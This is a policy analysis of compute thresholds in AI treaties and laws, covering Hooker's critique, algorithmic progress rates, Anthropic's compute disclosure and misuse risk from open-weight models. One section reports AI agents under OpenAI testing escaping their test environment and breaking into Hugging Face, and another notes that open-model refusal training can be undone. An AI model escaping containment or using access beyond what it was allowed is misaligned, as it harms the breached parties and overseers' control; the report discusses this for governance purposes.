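Compute can be a weak predictor of harm even if each of the four links between them is fairly strong. Suppose each link had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors in one link were unrelated to the errors in the others. The correlation between compute and harm would then be 0.8^4, or about 0.41, and compute would explain only about 17% of the variation in harm. The true figure could be higher or lower, since nobody has a good estimate for the last link.

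### Hooker's critique and the first-filter reply

The best-known critique of compute thresholds is by Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she concluded that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

Hooker argues that small models increasingly outperform large ones. Llama-3 8B beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker attributes this to better data, better architectures and techniques that developers apply after the main training run. She expects future architectures to change the relationship between compute and performance again.

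Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Code generation has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have been much more erratic. Many scaling studies rest on fewer than 100 models, and researchers have had trouble replicating some of the results. Policymakers need predictions far beyond the range of the data, where small errors matter most. Hooker found no explanation in any of the laws examined for why their drafters chose 10^25 or 10^26.

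Hooker proposes a moving threshold instead. Regulators would audit the top 5–10% of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures that might include compute. The EU similarly sets its poverty line at 60% of median income, so the line rises with wages.

The examples of small models are weak evidence because they compare models by parameters rather than compute. A small model trained on a lot of data may use more compute than a larger model trained on little, so the models probably differ less in compute than in parameters. Later results from Mertens and colleagues support Hooker for most models, but not for the record-holders, whose progress came mainly from compute. Hooker's remark that no deployed model had reached the US threshold is out of date if the estimate for GPT-4.5 is roughly right. But Hooker's complaint that the threshold numbers are unexplained still stands, because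 a scaling law does not show the level of compute at which a model becomes dangerous.

Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold used as a first filter only has to separate the few models that might be dangerous from the many that almost certainly are not. They argue that, in general, the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and less final the requirements based on it should be. Other regulators already use such filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks, although the number of users is an imprecise measure of harm.

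Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that testing every model, instead of only those above a threshold, would require thousands of expensive evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk, and that startups would suffer most. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommends that policymakers be able to change the metric as well as the threshold value.

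The argument that a compute threshold is a first filter is convincing when the threshold only triggers closer inspection. The two sides disagree less on this than the tone of the debate suggests, since Hooker also wants to select a small group of models for inspection, though by a better measure than compute. However, the argument handles false alarms better than missed dangers. A developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold loses some time and money on tests, while a dangerous model below it may go unexamined unless the law offers another route, as the EU's does.

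### When the threshold is a cap

A compute cap cannot serve as an initial filter for further testing, because nobody may train the models that regulators would test. By Heim and Koessler's own principle, a crude proxy should not determine a final requirement like this, so the defense of compute thresholds as an initial filter does not apply to caps.

A cap also makes it harder for regulators to learn whether it is set at the right level. Under a trigger, regulators get test results for models above the threshold and can raise it if those models prove safe. Under a cap, they would have to rely on smaller models, theory, or the work of an international laboratory allowed to exceed the limit.

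Dangerous models that a training limit misses are an even greater problem. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that the models developers can train below the limit must remain non-dangerous. Whether they do depends on the most efficient models, whereas a scaling law describes what a particular method achieves and a regression describes what is typical.

In the study by Mertens and colleagues, efficiency varied by a factor of 41 between the model at the 10th percentile and the one at the 90th. Suppose efficiency varied by the same factor among future models, and a typical one needed 10^26 FLOP to acquire some dangerous ability. If the variation were symmetrical, a model at the 90th percentile would be about 6.4 times as efficient as the typical one (the square root of 41). It would acquire the ability at about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and one model in ten would need even less. A cap at 10^26 FLOP would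 fail to stop any of these models. Lowering the cap to 1.6 × 10^25 would stop more of them, but it would also forbid typical models that were still far from dangerous. These figures are only illustrative, because the spread may be narrower among the largest training runs, where mistakes are expensive.

Treaty drafters have not agreed on a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Those four would prohibit training above 10^24, 10^25, 10^27 and 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. Three of them also set a lower threshold for licensing or monitoring, at one hundredth of the level where the ban begins. This fits another of Heim and Koessler's recommendations, that stricter requirements should start at higher thresholds, but that recommendation does not settle whether a ban should start at 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP.

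Another argument for a cap does not require compute to be an accurate measure of what a model can do. If a mistake above the threshold could be catastrophic and irreversible, it may be worth forbidding many harmless models to prevent one disaster. Uncertainty about what larger models can do then becomes a reason for the cap. The strength of this argument depends on how likely and how bad the disaster would be, and on how much society would lose by waiting. Scaling laws provide none of these figures. The argument also justifies only a cap low enough that models below it are not dangerous.

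### What the training total leaves out

Some techniques improve a model far more than their share of its training compute would suggest. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes a common unit for such gains. Researchers estimate how much training compute an unimproved model would need to match the improved one, then divide this by the original model's training compute. A result of 5 means the technique improves the model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. The fivefold to twentyfold gains that Heim and Koessler cite for post-training are in this unit. The estimate depends on a fitted curve, so it is unreliable for benchmarks where performance does not improve smoothly.

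The training compute total leaves out inference compute, which a model uses to reason at length before it answers. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) found that, for programs playing the board game Hex, compute during play could substitute for compute during training according to a simple rule. OpenAI later reported a similar pattern for o1. A chart reproduced in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* shows o1's performance on a mathematics competition improving smoothly with both kinds of compute.

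Recent trends suggest that the gain from longer answers is large. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But developers also used more reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, so the difference is best read as the combined effect of longer answers, this extra training, and any other advantages these models had.

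A wider definition could include inference compute, but it would have to specify how to measure it. The total over a model's lifetime mainly reflects how many people use it. The operations spent on a single task are more informative, and the company running the model could count them, but the number varies between tasks and nobody knows it before training. A treaty would therefore need a separate rule for inference compute, which would be difficult to enforce. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen use technology already in commercial operation, but Ansari judges none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models.

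Compute used for reinforcement learning after the main run is easier to count, and California's SB 53 already includes it, but the resulting total is hard to interpret. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that the gains follow an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, and finally levelling off at a ceiling. The scaling law for pre-training has no such rapid middle phase. The same number of operations can therefore improve a model a great deal or hardly at all, depending on where the developer is on the curve.

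Erben and colleagues report that the 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute used for post-training improved its reasoning disproportionately, though they caution that this is a single case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can become unreliable, because reinforcement learning and inference have become relatively more important. A treaty could require separate figures for pre-training and reinforcement learning compute, and inspectors would learn more from these than from the total. But no established scaling law covers both, so regulators would still need to test what the model can do.

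The gain from distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is the hardest of these gains to express as a number of operations. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on high-quality synthetic data. Its score on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the compute of its original training. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. A strong score, around 80%, had previously required about 34 billion parameters. The gain was specific to one kind of problem, and small models still seem to lack the flexibility of large ones across subjects.

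No comparable industry-wide figure exists for distillation. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers of smaller models were up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others. They mention stronger "teacher" models as one possible reason, along with better data and engineering, but their method cannot separate these causes.

A wider definition could count the operations the teacher performs to produce examples or grade the student's answers. This would often add little, because most of what the student gains comes from the teacher's own training. Counting that training as well would count too much. If a student used 10^23 FLOP and its teacher 10^26, the student's total would become about a thousand times larger, whether it had learned almost nothing or nearly everything the teacher could do.

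## How better algorithms lower the compute a capability needs

Distillation is one of many techniques that let a developer reach a given capability with less training compute. Others include better model designs, cleaner data and more efficient ways of adjusting the parameters. Researchers call the combined effect algorithmic progress. Because of it, a fixed threshold permits more capable models every year, and smaller companies become able to build models with abilities that only the largest companies could once produce. How long a treaty's limit stays useful depends largely on how fast algorithms improve, which has proved very hard to measure.

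### A simple model of the decline

If efficiency improves at a steady rate, the compute that a capability needs falls like this:

R(t) = R0 / g^t

R0 is the training compute the capability needs today, g is the yearly efficiency gain, and R(t) is the compute it will need t years from now. If g is 3, the capability needs a third as much compute after one year and a ninth as much after two. It comes within a limit T after

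t = log(R0 / T) / log(g) years.

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, and a treaty forbids training above 10^24, as MIRI's draft does. The requirement has to fall a hundredfold before a developer can produce the capability within the limit. That takes about 4.2 years if g is 3, two years if g is 10, and 1.1 years if g is 60. The table also shows a looser limit and a stricter one.

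| Limit (FLOP) | Reduction needed | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 10 times | 2.1 years | 1 year | 0.6 years |
| 10^24 | 100 times | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 10^23 | 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |

Making the limit ten times stricter adds about two years at the slowest of these rates and about seven months at the fastest, however strict the limit already is. A very strict limit therefore adds much less time if progress is fast.

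The cost of the capability falls with the compute it needs. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million and a run of 10^24 FLOP about $700,000. If g is 3 and the computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, cheaper chips would cut the cost of the smaller run to about $175,000 by the time it was enough for a capability that first needed 10^26 FLOP.

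*The Closing Window* describes two ways better algorithms weaken a treaty. First, developers may become able to train a dangerous model openly, in a monitored data centre, without crossing the threshold. States can fix this by lowering the threshold. Second, developers may become able to train a dangerous model on small clusters that nobody monitors, and lowering the threshold does not help inspectors find those clusters. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

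To keep blocking the same capability, states would have to divide the threshold by g every year. If g were 3, a threshold of 10^24 operations would fall to 10^22 after 4.2 years. Three H100s can perform 10^22 operations in 100 days. Lowering the threshold therefore works only until it reaches a level that inspectors cannot enforce. *The Closing Window* rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

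The formula is a simplification. It assumes that g stays constant and is the same for every capability. It also needs a value for R0, which nobody knows until someone has trained a model with the capability. A capability must also require some minimum amount of compute whatever the method, although nobody knows how much.

### How researchers estimate the yearly gain

The basic method compares two models from different years that perform equally well. If a model from 2022 used 8 × 10^23 FLOP and one from 2024 matched it with 10^23, the compute needed fell eightfold in two years, so g is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Studies combine many such comparisons, and their results vary widely. *The Closing Window* gives a range of 3 to 60, citing Ho and colleagues (2024), Scher (2025) and Ho (2026).

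The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law that let a parameter or token count for more in later models. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This makes g about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 across the interval.

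Scher asked how quickly later developers catch up with a performance level already reached. Scher's analysis grouped models by capability score and, within each group, tracked the models that reached the score with less compute than any before them. The downward slope of these records gave a rate of about 60.

One critic objected that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove most of the result. Scher replied with a test that left out one record-setting model at a time. Without Grok 3, the compute requirement in one group still seemed to fall by 3.5 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3,000-fold, a rate that probably reflects the method more than real progress. Scher thought the better reasons to doubt the method were the very wide interval of its results and their sensitivity to choices that should hardly matter.

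Errors in compute estimates distort g more when the models being compared were released close together. Suppose two equally good models appeared six months apart, and the older one used four times as much compute. That gives a g of 16. If the older model used only half as much compute as researchers thought, g drops to 4. Over a four-year gap, the same mistake would make g only about 19% too high. Since developers rarely publish their training compute, errors of this size are quite possible.

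The estimates also differ in what they measure. The method of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues describes the general trend among models, while Scher's follows the most efficient ones. The most efficient models are the better guide for a cap, if anyone can measure their efficiency well.

Pre-training loss also misses some of the improvement, because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Estimates based on this loss therefore leave out any progress in reinforcement-learning methods. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. Their pre-training losses were roughly the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Not all of the difference is an efficiency gain,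 because the extra training also took compute and o3 uses more compute on each answer.

Distillation can push the estimates in the other direction. A small model that learned from a large one looks very efficient if researchers count only the compute used to train the small model. Part of a high g may then depend on someone having trained the large model first. A cap that prevented the first dangerous model would also prevent distillation from it, so the capability might come within the limit more slowly than past records suggest. This delay would not apply to capabilities that existing models already have.

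A rough check suggests that a g of 60 is too high for general capability over several years. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At a g of 60, matching its abilities three years later would have taken only about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, enough to train a model of 100 million parameters on about 150 billion tokens. Models that small still seem to lack GPT-4's breadth. At a g of 3, the requirement would be about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly enough to train a model of 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which is much more plausible. Rates far above 3 may still hold for narrower skills or shorter periods, so a state planning a cap would be unwise to assume the lowest estimate.

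### Whether the gains depend on scale

The formula assumes that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that this assumption is wrong for some of the most important improvements.

"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" examines which inventions made training more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Earlier work by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implied that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold over that period. The researchers removed important innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. These innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. From other published work, the researchers estimated that the innovations they had not tested added less than another factor of ten. The combined gain was therefore less than 100-fold,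 far short of 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and the older LSTMs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The advantage of most other innovations they examined grew little. By extrapolating to larger runs and adding estimates from the literature, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

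The mathematics is fairly simple. If the avoidable error falls in proportion to C^(−a) with an old design and C^(−b) with a new one, then the old design needs G times as much compute to match the new one, where

G ∝ C^(b/a − 1).

When a and b are equal, G is the same at every scale. If b is 20% larger than a, a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies G by about 2.5. A value of g therefore has no clear meaning unless researchers state the scale at which they measured it.

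This slightly favors a low cap. A gain of less than 100 times over eleven years means g is at most about 1.5. At that rate, the capability in the earlier example would take at least eleven years to come within the 10^24 limit, rather than 4.2. People with little compute may also have benefited less from past research than the headline figures suggest.

But the result may not hold in the future. Developers have already switched to transformers, and nobody can predict whether another design will bring a similar jump. The experiments also covered only pre-training, so they do not measure what small models gain from reinforcement learning or from imitating larger ones.

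### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some used considerably less compute than that threshold. McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

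The figure appears comparable with the threshold in California's SB 53, which counts post-training by the same developer. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish's figure also includes post-training. It is less clear whether it covers the compute used to generate synthetic data, which could matter a great deal for models that learn from larger ones.

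The disclosure shows that 10^26 FLOP no longer separates frontier models from the rest. It does not give a value for g, because it does not pair the Claude models with older ones of equal ability, but it does allow a very rough lower bound. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took about 10^27.6 FLOP to train. If a Claude model surpassed it less than two years later with under 10^26 FLOP, that model needed at least 40 times less compute, which makes g greater than 6. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is five times too high, the bound drops to just under 3. Part of the improvement also comes from letting newer models reason for longer before they answer.

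McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist also thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. If they are right, g will rise over time. Suppose g were 3 in the first year, 6 in the second and 12 in the third. A capability needing 10^26 FLOP would then come within a 10^24 limit after about 2.7 years, compared with 4.2 years if g stayed at 3.

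McCandlish still thinks compute is an important basis for AI development, but that regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which it expects to affect its own models more than those of most competitors.

Readers disagreed about what the disclosure means for international agreements. backslashN called it "really bad news" for most proposals that depend on verifying compute. One of these, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public because it assumes inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners thought, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another reader concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause in AI development could not last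 as long.

Vladimir Nesov, who often estimates training compute on the forum, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. In Nesov's example, Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods of 2026 are three times as efficient, so a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. These numbers are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. The relevant figure for a treaty is the compute needed for the abilities it is meant to prevent, and the cheaper Claude models may not have those abilities.

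The exchange also shows how far off outside estimates can be. Nesov had guessed that Opus 4 series models, which are smaller than Fable, began with a pre-training run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but explored a figure four times lower after the disclosure. If researchers overstate the compute of recent models but have the right figures for older ones, their estimates of g will make progress look slower than it was.

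Nesov also speculates that Opus 4.8, one of the models trained with less compute, learned partly from the much larger Mythos 5. If so, the compute used to train Opus 4.8 itself would understate the total needed to produce it, and a developer who could not first train or copy a model like Mythos 5 might be unable to repeat the result with the same amount of compute.

### The Hugging Face break-in

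In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's SB 53 was the country's best-known law on frontier AI, but it did not cover the incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

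McCandlish blames the California law's reliance on 10^26 FLOP, IT之家 reports. This would be an example of algorithmic progress making a compute threshold ineffective less than a year after the law took effect. However, "reporting threshold" could also refer to the kind of harm that makes an incident reportable. California could fix a compute problem by lowering the number, but that would not close a gap caused by the definition of an incident.

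*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) explains that the break-in was reportable under the EU's AI Act, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says that OpenAI notified the European authorities. This fits McCandlish's explanation, since the EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, but it does not prove that explanation, because the two laws also differ in which incidents companies must report.

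In the findings at the start of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, California's legislators warned that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation. But McCandlish's disclosure suggests that models from a leading company had already fallen below the threshold.

In November 2026, California published a review of its AI safety laws. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the review's recommendations, which include baseline standards for all AI companies, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. Standards that apply to every company would still cover a developer that needed only a tenth of the compute it used to.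 A separate California Department of Technology report on the definition of a frontier model is due by 1 January 2027.

### Who benefits from better methods

Better algorithms help leading developers as well as those trying to catch up. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given capability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the leaders, can train a better model with the compute they already have.

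Suppose one company can use 10^26 FLOP for training and another can use 10^24, and a new method makes training ten times as efficient at every scale. The smaller company can now reach capabilities that previously took 10^25 FLOP, and the larger one can reach capabilities that previously took 10^27. The larger company still has a hundred times as much compute. Its lead could even grow if the method instead improved efficiency more in larger runs, as the switch to transformers did.

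Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the developers with the most compute will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. This gives governments some warning, so they can test the leading models, find out which abilities are dangerous and prepare defences before those abilities spread. A trigger preserves this warning because it lets the leading developers go ahead under supervision, while a cap gives up most of it to delay the discovery itself.

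An October 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) had the cyber capabilities that leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This lag reflects differences in compute, methods and release decisions, so it does not measure algorithmic progress alone, but it is a useful indication of how little warning defenders may have before anyone can download a comparable model.

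Imitation is part of the reason, because once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, others know that their own efforts are likely to succeed. After OpenAI released o1, several competitors produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite limited public information about it. Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that such spillovers are large enough to close the gap with the leaders.

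Secrecy about methods therefore gives a treaty only limited protection. If a rival can learn from a public product that a better algorithm exists, it does not need to steal that algorithm.

### How much compute new methods need

Researchers need compute to develop better algorithms because they have to train models to test their ideas. A cap on compute might therefore slow the algorithmic progress that would otherwise undermine the cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested how much a cap could slow this progress.

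Barnett, who also wrote *The Closing Window*, catalogued 36 innovations behind the pre-training of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total number of operations in the experiments and the combined speed of the hardware. Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would still have been possible under various limits.

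Many algorithmic improvements needed very little compute to develop. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 operations in total, on a single machine with eight chips. MIRI's limit for one training run is 25,000 times as high. FlashAttention, a faster way to perform one of the transformer's main calculations, took about 6 × 10^20 operations.

A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations. Some of these were faster ways of doing mathematically identical work, so researchers could check the result without training a whole model. They still needed many chips for a short time. For example, ZeRO, which spreads the memory needed for training across many chips, was tested on hardware with the peak speed of about 50 H100s. A limit on total operations would not have stopped this work, but a limit on the number of chips might have.

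Barnett therefore considers both kinds of limit. One would give each developer a compute budget, such as 10^21 operations a month, and the other would restrict how much hardware a developer could own and use. Both are stricter than the caps in most treaty proposals, which limit the size of each training run but let developers run any number of smaller experiments.

Even very tight limits would have allowed about half of the innovations, whether the limit was a budget equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or a hardware limit of eight H100s. That is half the size of the cluster that MIRI already considers hard to monitor. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight. By the same reasoning, US export controls on chips probably do little to slow it in rival states, which already have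 enough hardware for this kind of research.

Losing half of the innovations could still slow algorithmic progress. If all of them contributed equally and their effects multiplied, a g of 3 would fall to its square root, about 1.7. The capability in the earlier example would then take 8.4 years to come within a 10^24 limit, instead of 4.2. At a g of 60, the delay would grow only from 1.1 years to 2.2. Barnett did not measure how much each innovation contributed, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller. For example, banning half of the papers would slow progress very little if the ban did not cover the transformer.

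Caps may have more effect in the future, because experiments are using more compute. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the number of operations rose by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware rose by a factor of 2.14. Both grew faster than the performance a dollar buys, which Barnett puts at about 1.3 times a year, so cheaper chips alone don't explain the growth. If the trends continued to 2028, the typical innovation of this kind would need 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level could slow research noticeably.

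Several features of the study could bias this result, though not all in the same direction. The published experiments leave out failed attempts and much of the later work needed to confirm that an idea still works in large models, so research appears to need less compute than it does. The study also covers only open models and pre-training, whereas leading companies keep many of their methods secret and now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

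On the other hand, the researchers had little reason to save compute. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier or run the same hardware for longer. *The Closing Window* warns that if AI systems become able to do the research themselves, running existing models could also produce better algorithms without a large new training run. This is one reason MIRI's draft restricts research as well as compute.

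A cap would also change which ideas researchers pursue. When compute is scarce, the most valuable discovery is a method that needs less of it. Barnett thinks strict caps could plausibly shift research towards innovations that take little compute to develop and are most useful for small training runs. Those innovations would do the most to bring a dangerous capability below the threshold.

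## Thresholds for preventing misuse

A treaty against misuse works only if it keeps harmful capabilities from the least responsible actor who could otherwise obtain them. Most people who use a powerful model are harmless, but one attacker may be enough to cause the harm the treaty is meant to prevent. If 1,000 groups had a dangerous capability, and each independently had a 0.1% chance of using it for an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be about 63%. With ten such groups, it would be about 1%. The treaty therefore has to limit how many actors gain the capability, including those who never train a model themselves.

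An attacker could train a model, download one, steal one, or get past the safeguards of a model that a company runs on its own servers. A cap on training compute stops anyone from training new models above the cap, so nobody can download or steal such models either, but it does not affect models that already exist.

### Models that already exist

MIRI accepts this gap in its draft treaty, which would let people keep using older models trained with more than its limit of 10^24 FLOP. This suits MIRI's main aim of preventing superintelligence, because it thinks today's models are not close enough to pose that threat. It is less suited to preventing misuse since, as MIRI notes, AI companies can no longer rule out that their models substantially help novices with biological and chemical weapons.

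The gap matters most for open-weight models. A company that hosts its own model can monitor requests, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. Publishing a model's parameters, or weights, gives up these options permanently, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers can still train an open model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily.

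Tests of recent open models suggest that their safeguards are weak even before anyone tampers with them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models CAISI tested.

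AISI allowed models 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Running a model takes roughly 2 × N × T FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters and T is the number of tokens the model processes. Processing 100 million tokens with 55 billion active parameters therefore takes about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 1/90,000 of the compute for a training run at MIRI's limit. At list prices, an attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model.

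The largest open models are still too big to run on an ordinary home computer, but an attacker could rent a server that can run them. According to its model page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at four bits each. The page lists a server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible hardware. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year or less.

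### How falling costs widen access

Actors who cannot download a suitable model may eventually be able to train one. MIRI estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million. If cost rises in proportion to compute, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $100 million.

Suppose a harmful capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, and better algorithms cut the requirement threefold every year. After four years it will have fallen by a factor of 3^4, or 81:

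10^26 / 81 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

$100 million / 81 ≈ $1.2 million.

The table follows the cost year by year. The last column also assumes that the computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years.

| Years from now | Compute needed (FLOP) | Cost at constant chip prices | Cost with cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $33 million | $24 million |
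| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $11 million | $5.7 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $3.7 million | $1.4 million |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | $1.2 million | $330,000 |

If the capability costs $100 million, only governments and large companies can afford it. At $1.2 million, many small companies and some criminal groups could too. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect.

The example depends on several assumptions. Nobody knows whether any particular harmful capability needs 10^26 FLOP. The cost figures include only the computing for one successful run, and a newcomer would also have to pay for staff, data and failed attempts. The newcomer must also know the improved methods, some of which companies keep secret. The assumed yearly gain in efficiency affects the result most. If efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year, the run would still cost about $20 million after four years, while a tenfold yearly gain would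 reduce the cost to $10,000. MIRI thinks the recent trend is much faster than threefold a year.

In this example, California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would stop covering the capability almost at once, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 would stop after about two years. Heim and Koessler point out that lowering a threshold as algorithms improve keeps it at the same level of capability, but brings in more startups and academics, for whom compliance is a heavier burden. Raising it would spare them, which may be reasonable for many risks but is hard to defend for misuse, where the main danger is that a capability spreads to many small actors.

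### How far open models trail closed ones

An attacker does not have to wait four years or spend a million dollars if someone else trains a comparable model and publishes it. Researchers usually measure this risk as a lag, the time since a closed model first reached an open model's current score.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates the lag of open-weight models from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Epoch AI uses its own capability index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can complete. CAISI combines results in software, science, mathematics and hacking. Digital Watch reports CAISI's findings on DeepSeek V4 in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI measures only cyber capabilities, as does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months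 behind on cyber*.

| What the measure covers | Open model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best from the US | 177 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average for January to May 2026 | Leading open models | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | Leading open models | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
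| General ability, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | 8 months | Digital Watch |
| General ability, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Cyber, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Some of the variation comes from when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released its weights on 4 November, and the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had appeared.

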